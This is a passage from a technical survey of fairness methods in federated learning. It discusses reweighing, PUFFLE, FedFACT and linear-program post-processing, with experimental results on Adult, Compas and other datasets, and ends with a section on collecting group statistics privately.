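If group and label were unrelated, we would expect N(s) N(y) / N examples with group s and label y. Each example's weight is this expected number divided by the actual number, so examples of pairs that are rarer than expected count for more. After weighting, each pair counts as N(s) N(y) / N examples. Dividing by N(s) gives N(y) / N, so the share of favourable labels is the same in every group. Weighting doesn't change the size of each group or the overall number of favourable labels.

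Reweighing is therefore a special case of weighting by T(g, y) / S(g, y), in which the target keeps the federation's overall proportions of each group and each label but makes group and label independent. It doesn't change any labels, and *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes that it works with any model whose training method can use example weights.

Abay and colleagues proposed two versions. In local reweighing, each client applies the formula to its own counts and tells the server nothing. In global reweighing, the server adds up all clients' counts and sends everyone the same weights. The difference matters most when each client holds a single group. Suppose one client has 1,000 men, of whom 600 have favourable labels, and another has 1,000 women, of whom 200 do:

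| Examples | Number | Local weight | Global weight | Number after global weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, favourable | 600 | 1 | 0.67 | 400 |
| Men, unfavourable | 400 | 1 | 1.5 | 600 |
| Women, favourable | 200 | 1 | 2 | 400 |
| Women, unfavourable | 800 | 1 | 0.75 | 600 |

The local weights are all 1 because each client has data from only one group, so N(s) equals N and N(s, y) equals N(y). Neither client's data shows that the other group has a different rate of favourable labels. The global weights bring the weighted share of favourable labels to 40% in both groups.

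### Local reweighing when one group is scarce

Abay and colleagues trained logistic regression models on two standard datasets. Adult has 48,842 census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Compas has 7,215 records of defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. The sensitive attributes were sex and race, and every result is an average of three runs.

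They first divided the data evenly among eight parties for Adult and five for Compas. Local reweighing brought all four fairness measures within an acceptable range on Adult, and most on Compas, with little change in accuracy. An even split is the easy case for local reweighing because every party's local weights are close to the global ones.

They then gave two parties 3,735 Adult records each and varied the mix of groups. In one setting, the first party had 85% men and the second had 85% women. In the others, these majorities were 99% or 100%. Local reweighing had almost no effect at 100%, as expected from the formula. But at 99% it still brought most measures within the acceptable range, and Abay and colleagues conclude that the method can work when a group makes up as little as 1% of a party's data.

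That result is surprising, because local weights barely change the pooled data in such a case. Suppose ten typical men and ten typical women swap places in the two-client example. The first client now has 990 men and 10 women, and 59.6% of its labels are favourable. Local reweighing gives both sexes a favourable rate of 59.6% at this client and 20.4% at the other. Across the federation, the rate is still 59.2% for men and 20.8% for women. The gap has shrunk only from 40 points to 38.4, whereas global weights would close it.

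Long local training could explain the result. Each client's weighted data show no link between sex and label, so a model trained nearly to its optimum on them learns not to use sex. Averaging two such models gives another that doesn't use it. If each client took only one step before averaging, the average would follow the pooled data and learn most of the gap. Local reweighing may depend on the same drift that harms FedAvg elsewhere. It also depends on very few records, since 1% of 3,735 is 37.

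### Global reweighing with noisy counts

For global reweighing, each party adds random noise to its count for every pair of group and label and sends the noisy counts to the server, which calculates the weights from their totals. The formula printed in the paper divides by a single party's count for the pair, which would make the weights about eight times too large with eight equal parties. Abay and colleagues must have meant the total over all parties.

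They tested this version only on Adult, divided evenly among eight parties. These are the results for sex, with the spread over three runs:

| ε | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference | Average odds difference | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.71 ± 0.01 |
| 1.0 | −0.04 ± 0.01 | −0.02 ± 0.09 | 0.00 ± 0.06 | 0.65 ± 1.11 |
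| 0.8 | −0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.71 ± 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 ± 0.09 | 0.14 ± 0.26 | 0.09 ± 0.16 | 1.84 ± 1.78 |
| 0.2 | −0.05 ± 0.05 | 0.04 ± 0.04 | 0.02 ± 0.04 | 0.85 ± 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.20 ± 0.17 | 0.13 ± 0.11 | 2.02 ± 1.62 |

The first three measures are the women's rate minus the men's, so zero is ideal. Average odds difference averages the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. Disparate impact is the women's rate of favourable predictions divided by the men's, so its ideal value is 1.

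Abay and colleagues report that the F1 score was steady down to ε = 0.4 and then dropped significantly. Since most fairness measures stayed acceptable until ε = 0.01, they conclude that the method is effective with ε as low as 0.4. The table gives little support for that value. Every figure except the average statistical parity difference is better at ε = 0.2 than at 0.4, despite twice the noise, and the results also vary less between runs. If the spreads are standard deviations, the equal opportunity difference of 0.14 at ε = 0.4 has a standard error of 0.15, so it is compatible with no gap.

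The privacy noise is also too small to explain these swings. If it is Laplace noise that protects one record, its standard deviation at ε = 0.4 is about 3.5 for each party's count and 10 for the total over eight parties. The rarest pair is women who earn more than $50,000, and the training data have about 1,400 of them, going by the proportions in the copy of Adult that Ezzeldin and colleagues used. The noise changes their weight by less than 1% at ε = 0.4 and by about 1.4% at ε = 0.2. It should matter much only at ε = 0.01, where the change is nearly 30%. Most of the variation in the other rows, and probably the fall in F1 at ε = 0.2, must come from training itself.

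So ε = 0.4 is probably enough for Adult because its counts are large. With only 20 examples of a pair, the same noise would often change the weight by half, and with fewer it could make the total zero or negative. The privacy guarantee covers only the counts, not the models that the parties send during training.

The even split is a bigger weakness of this test, because parties with the same mix of groups and labels can compute nearly the same weights from their own data, without adding noise or reporting counts. Abay and colleagues did not test global reweighing on the parties that each had data on only one sex, where local reweighing fails and the counts are needed.

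### An unstable ratio

Disparate impact varied much more than the other measures. In the test with 85% of one sex at each party, it averaged 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.55, which is larger than the entire width (0.4) of the range that Abay and colleagues accept. They conclude that the measure is unreliable in federated learning.

The problem comes from dividing by a small number. If a model approves one woman in 100 and two men in 100, the ratio is 0.5. Approving one more woman raises the ratio to 1 but changes the difference between the rates by only one percentage point. A model can also look fair by the difference but fail by the ratio. Approval rates of 12% for women and 17% for men would give the figures in the ε = 1.4 row, a difference of only five points but a ratio of 0.71. If the accepted range is centred on 1, only the ε = 0.2 row falls inside it.

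The other three measures had a standard deviation of about 0.2, which is why Abay and colleagues consider them more reliable. But 0.2 is 20 points, more than the gap of about 18 points in favourable predictions that Ezzeldin and colleagues found on Adult without any correction. This variation may be partly due to the inputs. Abay and colleagues kept only sex, race, age band and education band from Adult, which gives many people identical inputs and therefore identical predictions. A slight change in the model can then change the prediction for all of them at once.

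### Global weights for uneven clients

Ezzeldin and colleagues later compared both versions on unevenly divided data, using 20 random seeds. They applied global reweighing without noise, to see it at its best. A parameter α controlled how unevenly they divided the sexes. At α = 0.1, one client in a sample split had 128 women and 29,839 men, while α = 5,000 is nearly an even split. These are the equal opportunity gaps on Adult, in percentage points, with negative numbers meaning that women did worse:

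| Method | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 10 | α = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −17.4 | −17.3 | −17.6 | −17.9 | −18.0 |
| Local reweighing | −6.5 | −4.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Global reweighing | −3.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

Global weights helped most where clients differed most, and made no real difference from α = 0.5 upwards. Local reweighing removed more than half of the gap even at α = 0.1, which agrees with Abay and colleagues' finding that a few members of a group can be enough. On Compas, neither version reduced the gap much. At α = 0.1, the gap between racial groups was 6.5 points with FedAvg, 6.2 with local weights and 6.0 with global weights.

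They also tested a setup in which two clients held only women and three held only men. Local reweighing did about as well as FedAvg, and global reweighing reduced the equal opportunity gap by only 15%. The clients also had very different shares of high earners, from under 1% to 64% in one sample split. Weights shared by all clients don't remove this difference, so drift during local training may have limited the gain. PrivFairFL, which collects counts privately, also tests clients that each hold only one group.

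### Clients that join or leave

Global weights are right only for the clients whose counts were used to compute them. Suppose a third client joins the two in the example, with data on 1,000 women, of whom 600 have favourable labels. Women now have 800 favourable labels and 1,200 unfavourable ones. The old weights of 2 and 0.75 turn these counts into 1,600 and 900, which reverses the gap: 64% of women's weighted labels are favourable, while men's figure is still 40%. The right weights for women are now 1.17 for favourable labels and 0.89 for unfavourable ones.

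Abay and colleagues say that global reweighing is unsuitable for federations whose membership changes, because the weights would need constant recalculation. Each new collection of counts also weakens privacy. A client's local weights, by contrast, stay the same whoever else takes part.

### Equal labels, unequal predictions

Reweighing equalises label rates across groups in the training data, but it doesn't directly equalise the model's predictions. *Through the Data Management Lens*, a 2021 evaluation of fair classifiers, explains the assumption that predictions shouldn't depend on the group if the training labels don't and the predictions are close to those labels. This assumption is weak because the model makes predictions for real people, whose labels do depend on the group.

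In one extreme version of the two-client example, the inputs reveal every person's label. A model can then get every example right with or without reweighing, in which case it approves 60% of men and 20% of women. In the opposite extreme, sex is the only input, and an unweighted model approves all men and refuses all women. Reweighing gives both sexes a 40% chance of a favourable label, so a model that approves anyone above 50% refuses everybody. This satisfies statistical parity but doesn't help women.

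Between these extremes, reweighing acts like a change of threshold. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, describe this for logistic regression with the group among its inputs. Write the log-odds of a probability p as ln(p / (1 − p)). Reweighing then shifts everyone in a group by

log-odds of the overall favourable rate − log-odds of the group's favourable rate

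The shift is −0.81 for the men in the example and +0.98 for the women. A model that used to approve anyone with at least a 50% chance of a favourable label now approves men at 69% or above and women at 27% or above. These figures are exact only with plenty of data and a model of the right form, but they explain why one group's gains come with losses for the other.

Ionescu and colleagues measured those losses in 3,000 rounds of simulated, non-federated medical data. In one setting, 20% of people belonged to a group in which 13.5% had the condition, compared with 10% of everyone else. Reweighing halved the gap in positive predictions, but the share of sick people in the smaller group that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members. About three quarters of the apparent improvement in equal opportunity came from this increase in missed cases.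 Most of the harm falls on the smaller group because its rate is further from the overall rate, which the larger group dominates. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so the shift wasn't visible in that measure.

Before reweighing, one of the six kinds of model, a decision tree, missed almost the same share of sick people in both groups. Afterwards, the shares differed by 4.3 percentage points. The simulated labels were accurate, however. If doctors underdiagnose a group, its recorded rate of illness is too low, and a correction that raises the group's predicted risk may be appropriate.

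The federated results on Adult show the same limit. With the data split almost evenly, global reweighing left a statistical parity gap of 10.8 points, down from 17.7 with FedAvg, although the weighted training data had no gap. The equal opportunity gap nearly disappeared, but the formula doesn't guarantee that either. Constraints during training act more directly on the predictions.

### Fairness at each client

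Newer federated tests have mostly used local weights and examined each client separately. *FeDa4Fair* (Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues, 2025) treated the 50 US states and Puerto Rico as clients and predicted income from census data. It removed some records so that every client had a clear bias by sex or race. Compared with models that clients trained alone, local reweighing by sex reduced the gap in favourable predictions between men and women at every client, but generally increased the gap by race. The gap by race was still smaller than under FedAvg.

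In a second test with five racial groups, the worst-affected groups varied by state. After federated training with reweighing, the small residual category "Others" had the largest gap in more states. But the weights were again based on sex, so this is evidence of a side effect and doesn't show how reweighing by race would perform.

Ezzeldin and colleagues tried local reweighing by race on income data from the same 51 places, without removing records. This slightly widened the equal opportunity gap, from 6.2 to 6.6 points. The share of white people ranged from 26% in Hawaii to 96% in Vermont, and local weights can't correct for differences between states.

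Clients may also reduce bias more by training alone. Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025), in *Benefits of the Federation?*, used 20 of these clients and altered their data so that ten were biased mainly by sex and ten mainly by marital status. They compared three federated fairness methods, including local reweighing, with models that each client trained and corrected alone. The local models reduced bias more for most clients, but they used a different correction method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joining a federation. A federation that corrected for one attribute often made matters worse for clients whose data was biased mainly by the other.

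On the income data, Corbucci and colleagues got fairer results by splitting the clients into two federations according to the attribute that each client needed to correct, though accuracy fell slightly. But forming these groups requires clients to reveal how their own data are biased.

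## Using group statistics during and after training

A model can treat groups differently even when its training data are balanced. Suppose a clinic has data on 50 sick men, 50 healthy men, 50 sick women and 50 healthy women. All the reweighing weights are 1, so reweighing changes nothing. The model's only input is chest pain, which affects 90% of the sick men, 60% of the sick women and 10% of the healthy people. If the model diagnoses everyone with chest pain, it finds 45 of the 50 sick men but only 30 of the 50 sick women. The clinic can detect this 30-point gap from counts of the model's predictions, but not from group-and-label counts alone.

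Methods that correct predictions during training need new counts repeatedly, because the predictions change as the model changes. Some methods that adjust a finished model need the counts only once.

### Fairness on an unknown mix of people

Even a model with fair predictions on the training data can be unfair to a different mix of people. Du, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness-aware Agnostic Federated Learning*, try to prevent this without knowing the new mix. They assume that people with the same inputs have the same chance of each label everywhere, and they weight each training example x by

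θ(x) = Σₘ αₘ Kₘ(x), where Kₘ(x) = exp(−‖x − bₘ‖² / 2σ²)

Kₘ is a kernel, a function that is largest at its centre bₘ and falls off around it. Raising αₘ gives more weight to examples that resemble bₘ. The clients look for model parameters w that make the weighted loss small, while the server looks for the αₘ that make it large:

min over w, max over α: (1/n) Σᵢ θ(xᵢ) ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The weights must average 1, and the model must meet a fairness constraint with the same weights:

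|(1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄) θ(xᵢ) d(xᵢ)| ≤ τ

Here sᵢ is 0 or 1 depending on the person's group, s̄ is the average of sᵢ over all clients, and d(xᵢ) is the distance from the model's decision boundary, with a sign showing which side the person is on. The constraint limits how closely the model's scores follow group membership. It is a proxy for statistical parity, which is hard to train on directly because the number of favourable predictions changes in jumps and so provides no gradient.

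For each kernel, a client sends the server the sums over its examples of Kₘℓ, Kₘ and Kₘ(s − s̄)d. If Kₘ were 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else, the sum of Kₘ would be an ordinary group count. Clients also send the terms needed to calculate the shared fairness penalty. The server uses only totals, so secure aggregation could hide each client's figures. But every client needs the kernel centres, and Du and colleagues took their 200 centres from the training data. A real federation would need to use public or invented examples as centres to avoid sharing people's records.

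They tested the method on Adult and on Dutch, a set of 60,420 census records from the Netherlands, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The task in both was to predict high income. For Adult, one client had people who worked for private companies and the other had everyone else. The training data contained 80% of the first client's people and 20% of the second's, and the rest formed the test set. These are averages over 20 runs, with the statistical parity gap in percentage points:

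| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult gap | Dutch accuracy | Dutch gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | 80.0% | 14.8 | 79.5% | 19.5 |
| With an ordinary fairness constraint | 75.3% | 8.5 | 70.1% | 9.6 |
| Du and colleagues' method | 76.3% | 2.0 | 72.1% | 3.7 |

The ordinary constraint left a gap of only 2.4 points on Adult when the test data had the same mix as the training data, but it failed when the mix changed. Weighting the loss but not the constraint still left a gap of 6.7 points on Adult, so the weights in the constraint matter.

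The experiments don't support the paper's claim of guaranteed fairness on unknown data. The server searches for the weights with the highest loss among those that already meet the fairness limit, so it never looks for the mix on which the model is least fair. Making the model fairer also removed much of what it had learned. With an unchanged mix, the method was 77.5% accurate on Adult, while a model that predicts a low income for everyone would be about 75% accurate with no fairness gap.

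### PUFFLE's adjustable penalty

Corbucci, Heikkilä and colleagues (2024), in *PUFFLE*, let the federation choose a target for the statistical parity gap and a level of privacy. At each training step, a client combines two gradients:

g = (1 − λ) g_loss + λ g_gap

Following g_loss makes the predictions more accurate, while following g_gap reduces the disparity. The method defines disparity as the largest value, over all groups a and predictions y, of

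P(Ŷ = y | G = a) − P(Ŷ = y | G ≠ a)

After each batch, the client raises λ if the disparity is above the target and lowers λ if the disparity is below it, keeping λ between 0 and 1. With a step size of 1 and no momentum from earlier batches, a disparity of 0.16 and a target of 0.06 would raise λ by 0.10.

A client that has data on only one group can't calculate the disparity, so it needs figures from the server. After each round, clients report how many people in each group received a favourable prediction. They report the size of each group only once, because it doesn't change, and the server works out the unfavourable predictions by subtraction. Suppose one client has 1,000 men, of whom the model approves 700, and another has 1,000 women, of whom it approves 100. The server adds up the counts and sends the rates, 70% and 10%, to the clients in the next round. Each client can then compare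 its own rate with the other group's and reduce the gap, the first by approving fewer men and the second by approving more women.

The published pseudocode calculates these rates incorrectly. It divides the 700 approved men by all 800 approved people, which gives men's share of approvals, 87.5%, instead of their approval rate.

PUFFLE divides its privacy budget into three parts, with ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ and δ divided the same way. The first part covers training, where clients limit the size of each example's gradient and add noise. The second covers the disparity used to update λ, which needs noise at every local step. The third covers the counters, which need noise once in each round the client joins. Clients add all the noise themselves, and it protects individual records. But the budget doesn't account for two steps in the pseudocode, where clients report their training accuracy without noise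 and use the exact disparity to set λ at the start of each round.

Corbucci and colleagues tested PUFFLE on three datasets, with sex as the sensitive attribute. CelebA has 202,599 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise smiles. The other two are Dutch and income data on 1.66 million people from the 50 US states and Puerto Rico. They divided CelebA and Dutch among 150 clients, half of which lacked one sex or one combination of sex and label. These results use the adjustable λ:

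| Data | ε | Target gap | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | No privacy | None | 90.8% | 17.0 |
| CelebA | 5 | 9 | 80.7% | 8.5 |
| CelebA | 5 | 4 | 68.3% | 4.0 |
| Dutch | No privacy | None | 81.0% | 24.6 |
| Dutch | 0.5 | 12 | 70.3% | 10.4 |
| Dutch | 0.5 | 6 | 63.3% | 4.7 |
| US income | No privacy | None | 78.2% | 23.6 |
| US income | 1 | 12 | 77.3% | 6.2 |
| US income | 1 | 6 | 77.1% | 6.7 |

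On the US income data, most of the gap disappeared, and accuracy fell by about one point. On CelebA, the strictest target lowered accuracy by 22.5 points, a quarter of the original accuracy, although the paper's abstract gives 17% as the worst case. Privacy noise alone accounted for only 3.4 of those points. A fixed λ, chosen by trying different values, reached the same 4-point gap with 77.5% accuracy. The adjustable version is easier to set up, because a target gap is easier to understand than a value of λ, but it isn't always more accurate.

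PUFFLE can't handle a federation in which some clients' data are biased against women and other clients' data against men. Such a federation can be unfair at individual clients even if its overall gap is small.

### Why local and global fairness can conflict

Let qₖ(g) be the share of group g's members who are at client k. If a model is locally fair, it approves the same share rₖ of both groups at client k, and the global statistical parity gap is

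Σₖ (qₖ(1) − qₖ(0)) rₖ

The gap is zero if both groups are spread over the clients in the same way, or if the approval rate is the same at every client. Otherwise, a locally fair model is globally fair only if the differences happen to cancel out.

Take again two banks with 100 applicants each, of whom 90 are women at the first and 90 are men at the second. At the first bank, 40% of each sex would repay a loan, and at the second, 80% would. A model that predicts perfectly is locally fair, but it approves 44% of all women and 76% of all men. Closing either kind of gap has a minimum cost in errors:

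| Requirement | Fewest errors in 200 decisions | Global gap | Local gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local parity | 0 | 32 | None |
| Global parity | 32 | None | 36 at one bank, for example |
| Both | 40 | None | None |

One way to reach global parity with 32 errors is for the first bank to approve 32 women who wouldn't repay. That bank then approves 76% of its women but only 40% of its men, so the global correction creates a local gap. To satisfy both global and local parity, the banks must have the same approval rate. If both approved 60% of applicants, for example, the first bank would approve 20 people who wouldn't repay, and the second would refuse 20 who would.

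If each bank had 50 women and 50 men, the perfect model would meet both requirements without errors. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from the uneven distribution of women and men across the banks, combined with their different repayment rates. Under equal opportunity, this conflict never arises with a perfect model, but it can with an imperfect one.

### Adjusting a finished model with a linear program

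*The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* calculates how much accuracy a federation must give up to keep both kinds of gap within chosen limits. The clients first train a model with FedAvg. Each client then sends the server two fractions for every pairing of group and label: the share of its examples that have that pairing, and the share that have it and are predicted correctly. With two sexes and four diagnoses, each client sends 16 numbers. The server also needs to know how many examples each client has.

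Let z(y, g, k) be the share of people with label y and group g at client k whose label the adjusted model gets right. The server chooses these rates to maximise accuracy:

Σ P(y, g, k) · z(y, g, k)

For equalized odds, the local limits are |z(y, 1, k) − z(y, 0, k)| ≤ tₖ for every label y and client k. The global limit t₀ applies to the same difference after averaging each group's rates over clients. Because the objective and all the limits are linear, standard software can solve the problem quickly.

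The server also has to choose rates that a client can produce by mixing the trained model's predictions with fixed answers. Suppose the model recognises 90% of sick women, 70% of sick men and 90% of healthy people of both sexes. To bring women down to the men's rate, a client could keep the model's prediction for a random 75% of women, and label another 22.5% healthy and the remaining 2.5% sick regardless of their data. It would then recognise 0.75 × 90% + 2.5% = 70% of sick women and still 90% of healthy women. This satisfies equalized odds, but it makes the diagnosis worse for women and no better for men.

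The framework's tests used three datasets and a different fairness criterion for each. The Adult test had two clients, divided by whether people had a PhD, and measured statistical parity by sex. PublicCoverage has data on health insurance from the 50 US states, and the test measured equal opportunity by race. HM10000 has 10,000 skin images, divided among five age-based clients, and the test measured equalized odds by sex. The local gap is the average over clients:

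| Data | Limits | Local gap | Global gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 28.7 | 22.6 | 84.5% |
| Adult | Global only | 15.5 | 0.3 | 81.0% |
| Adult | Both | 3.9 | 0.3 | 81.0% |
| PublicCoverage | None | 10.3 | 6.2 | 77.8% |
| PublicCoverage | Global only | 16.3 | 0.1 | 76.6% |
| PublicCoverage | Both | 4.1 | 0.1 | 76.4% |
| HM10000 | None | 42.1 | 19.8 | 75.4% |
| HM10000 | Global only | 24.1 | 4.8 | 74.9% |
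| HM10000 | Both | 11.3 | 5.6 | 69.4% |

On PublicCoverage, the global limit alone raised the average local gap from 10.3 to 16.3 points, which is the conflict expected from the bank example. It reduced the local gap on the other two datasets, so the conflict isn't inevitable. Adding local limits barely lowered accuracy on Adult or PublicCoverage, but lowered it by 5.5 points on the skin images.

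A further test on the skin images varied how unevenly women were spread over the five clients. The loss is a percentage of the original accuracy:

| Share of women at the clients | Loss from tightening both limits from 30 to 5 points | Loss from tightening only the global limit, with local limits at 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% at each | 5.5% | 0% |
| 20% to 60% | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| 10% to 90% | 8.1% | 2.5% |

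The last column fits the formula for the global gap. When women were spread evenly across clients, local fairness already kept the global gap small, so tightening the global limit didn't reduce accuracy. In the most uneven case, the tighter global limit itself reduced accuracy. However, that case also had a higher average share of women, 50% instead of 40%, so uneven spread may not explain the whole difference.

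To protect privacy, clients can add Laplace noise to the fractions they send. On Adult, the local and global gaps rose from 2.4 and 1.7 points at ε = 1 to 7.6 and 7.2 points at ε = 0.05, while accuracy stayed between 81% and 82%. The paper describes this as privacy for whole clients, but hiding a whole client at ε = 0.05 would require noise with a scale of at least 20 on fractions between 0 and 1. The noise in these tests must therefore protect single records. The noise also doesn't protect the model that the clients trained beforehand.

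Secure aggregation wouldn't work here, because the server needs each client's own fractions to set that client's limits.

### FedFACT's limits for each client

Zhang and colleagues designed FedFACT to meet both kinds of limit without random answers. It minimises the error rate while keeping the global gap below one limit and each client's gap below a separate limit for that client. It attaches a penalty to each limit and raises that penalty when the model exceeds the limit. One version works during training and another works on a finished model.

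During training, the penalties change how much the loss rewards each prediction. If women receive too few favourable predictions, the loss gives a larger reward for predicting the favourable class for women, including some women whose label is unfavourable. Each client trains a personal model alongside the shared one and combines the two models' predictions.

After training, FedFACT leaves the model unchanged and uses the penalties to adjust its class scores, then picks the class with the highest adjusted score. With two classes, this means a separate threshold for each group at each client. PrivFairFL also sets thresholds by group. Moving a threshold changes the least certain predictions, so it should reduce accuracy less than replacing predictions at random.

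In the training version, each client sends the server its contribution to the global gap. For statistical parity among women, the contribution for each class is the fraction of all women in the federation who are at that client and receive that prediction, minus the corresponding fraction of all people in the federation. These contributions are rescaled counts of predictions by group, which clients have to recalculate every round. In the version for finished models, clients instead send the gradient of the calibration objective with respect to the global penalties.

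The paper's discussion of privacy mentions only the penalties and, during training, the model as being shared. But to calculate their contributions, clients also need the federation's totals for each group and, for equal opportunity, its totals for each combination of group and label. The server only has to add up the contributions, so secure aggregation could hide each client's contribution. The penalties for local limits never leave the client.

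Zhang and colleagues tested FedFACT on Adult, Compas, CelebA and ENEM, which has results from a Brazilian school exam. Compas had two clients and the others had five. One split varied each client's mix of groups, and another varied how strongly group and label were linked at each client. These are the results for the finished-model version with both limits, using statistical parity and the largest gap at any client:

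| Data | What varied between clients | Accuracy, FedAvg → FedFACT | Global gap | Largest local gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Group mix | 84.5% → 82.7% | 17.7 → 1.3 | 23.1 → 2.7 |
| Adult | Link between group and label | 85.3% → 81.3% | 16.0 → 0.5 | 23.6 → 2.9 |
| Compas | Group mix | 69.7% → 67.3% | 27.7 → 1.4 | 35.9 → 6.4 |
| Compas | Link between group and label | 69.1% → 64.4% | 25.1 → 4.1 | 40.4 → 6.8 |

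Improving fairness reduced accuracy about twice as much when the link between group and label varied. On CelebA and ENEM, though, the drop was nearly the same for both splits, at about 2.1 and 1.4 points respectively.

In the same experiments with varying group mixes, the linear program reached 81.1% accuracy on Adult, with a global gap of 2.6 points and a largest local gap of 5.9. FedFACT's finished-model version did better on all three measures. Its training version was less consistent. On Compas, that version was 61.2% accurate, below the linear program's 64.5%, although its gaps were smaller.

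Adding local limits made a clear difference in one case, Adult with a varying link between group and label. With only a global limit, the training version left a gap of 9.6 points at one client. Local limits reduced the largest gap to 2.4 points but lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 81.2%.

On new data, FedFACT didn't always stay within its limits. With a limit of one point, the largest local gap on Compas was still more than six points. Zhang and colleagues attribute such violations to the small number of examples. Loosening the global and local limits to four points raised accuracy on Compas only from 67.3% to 68.0%, while the global gap grew to 6.5 points.

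### When privacy noise hides unfairness

Noise in the group labels themselves can make a model look fairer than it is. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *FedPF*, have clients replace some people's recorded group at random before training. With two groups of equal size, this multiplies the measured gap by

(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1, a true gap of 18 points appears as 8.3 points, and at ε = 0.1 it appears as 0.9. A system that corrects only gaps above 10 points would miss it in both cases. Because the probability of a replacement is known, the server can calculate the factor by which the gap shrinks and divide by it to undo the shrinkage. But this also multiplies the random error, by about 2 at ε = 1 and by 20 at ε = 0.1.

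*Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (Xue and Yu, 2026) keeps the true group labels and instead adds noise to the statistics to protect individual records. Several servers, such as those at hospitals, hold data from the same distribution, and each sends its noisy statistics to a central server.

Half of each server's data goes towards estimating everyone's chance of a favourable label. The other half goes towards choosing a threshold for each group. Let π₁ and π₀ be the groups' shares of the population. The classifier approves people whose estimated chance is at least

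1/2 + v / (2π₁) in group 1, and 1/2 − v / (2π₀) in group 0

The central server looks for the smallest shift v that brings the statistical parity gap within a limit t. If group 1 is 30% of the population and v = 0.06, the thresholds are 60% for group 1 and 46% for group 0.

To choose v, the central server needs the number of people who would get a favourable prediction at many possible values. Each server sorts its people into 64 intervals, according to the value of v at which their prediction would change. It counts the people in each interval, in each pair of neighbouring intervals, in each block of four, and so on. One person affects only one count at each of the six levels, so adding noise to the counts uses the privacy budget six times, rather than the 64 times needed to add noise separately for 64 values. The central server can find the number of people beyond any value by summing the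 counts from at most one block at each level.

Xue and Yu prove that, under their assumptions, the true gap is with high probability at most t plus a small excess that shrinks as the amount of data grows. A federation that needs the true gap to stay below t can aim for a limit slightly below t.

They also divide the classifier's shortfall in accuracy, compared with the best classifier that meets the limit, into four parts. Suppose n examples are spread evenly over S servers with the same ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the four parts are:

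| Source of error | Size |
|---|---|
| Learning to classify | n^(−β(1+γ)/(2β+d)) |
| Privacy noise in the classifier | (n²ε²/S)^(−β(1+γ)/(2β+2d)) |
| Estimating the fairness shift | n^(−(1+γ)/(2γ)) |
| Privacy noise in the fairness shift | (n²ε²/S)^(−(1+γ)/(2γ)) |

Here d is the number of inputs, β is larger when the chance of a favourable label changes more smoothly with the inputs, and γ is larger when fewer people are close to the threshold. The two fairness terms disappear if the best classifier already meets the limit without a shift. Only the privacy terms depend on S. Spreading the same data over five servers instead of one divides n²ε²/S by five, which makes both privacy terms larger.

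Simulation results were consistent with this. Xue and Yu spread 7,200 examples evenly over one to five servers and tested the classifiers on 2,500 new ones. With one server, the method performed about as well as a simpler algorithm designed for a single server. The error rate rose with the number of servers, which Xue and Yu attribute to less data at each server and more noise overall.

The simulation shows how much dividing data among servers worsens results under differential privacy, but not how much differences between clients do, because every server's data came from the same distribution. The tests on real data used only one server, with data from Adult and a set of law school applications.

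## Collecting the counts privately

A client's counts can reveal private facts even if the client never shares its records. Suppose a village clinic reports three HIV-positive patients one week and four the next, and saw only one new patient in between. Anyone who knows who that patient was can work out the diagnosis. A phone's counts can also reveal which group its owner belongs to. If an app reports how many advertisements its user liked and disliked, separately for women and men, every phone sends zeros for one sex. The counts therefore reveal the user's sex to the server, as well as how often they like advertisements.

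Astraea's clients send their counts in this unprotected form. The alternatives differ in what the server sees, how much noise ends up in the totals, what resources they need and whom the clients have to trust.

### Adding noise once or 10,000 times

Suppose 10,000 clients each count their examples of one class, and the total has to satisfy differential privacy at ε = 1 for single records. If a trusted party adds Laplace noise once to the true total, the noise has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. If each client instead adds the same kind of noise to its own count before sending it, the variances add up to 20,000, and the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 141. In general, when each of n clients adds noise, the error is √n times as large as when a trusted party adds it once.

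An error of 141 barely matters for a class with 50,000 examples, but it hides a class with 50. In a federation of four hospitals, the error would rise only from 1.4 to 2.8, so client-side noise reduces the accuracy of hospitals' totals much less than that of phones' totals. The advantage of client-side noise is that clients don't have to trust the server. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) notes that Google, Apple and Microsoft use it to collect usage statistics.

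Secure aggregation hides the individual counts without adding noise to the total. Suppose client C has no examples of class 4 and client D has 50. The two agree on a random mask, say 731. C sends 0 + 731 and D sends 50 − 731, and the server gets 50 when it adds the two messages. In a real protocol, each client shares masks with several others and the arithmetic wraps around at a large number, so each message looks random. If D drops out after agreeing on the mask, the 731 stays in the sum. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) notes that protocols need additional masking and secret sharing to handle dropouts.

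Clients can also combine the two methods. Each adds a small part of the noise and sends the result through secure aggregation. The part is far too small to protect the client's own count, but the server sees only the sum. *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (2025) points out that the total noise is then the same as if a trusted party had added it. For one total over 10,000 clients at ε = 1, the options compare as follows:

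| Method | What the server sees | Standard deviation of the noise | Cost | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reports | Every client's exact counts | 0 | One short message per client | Full trust in the server |
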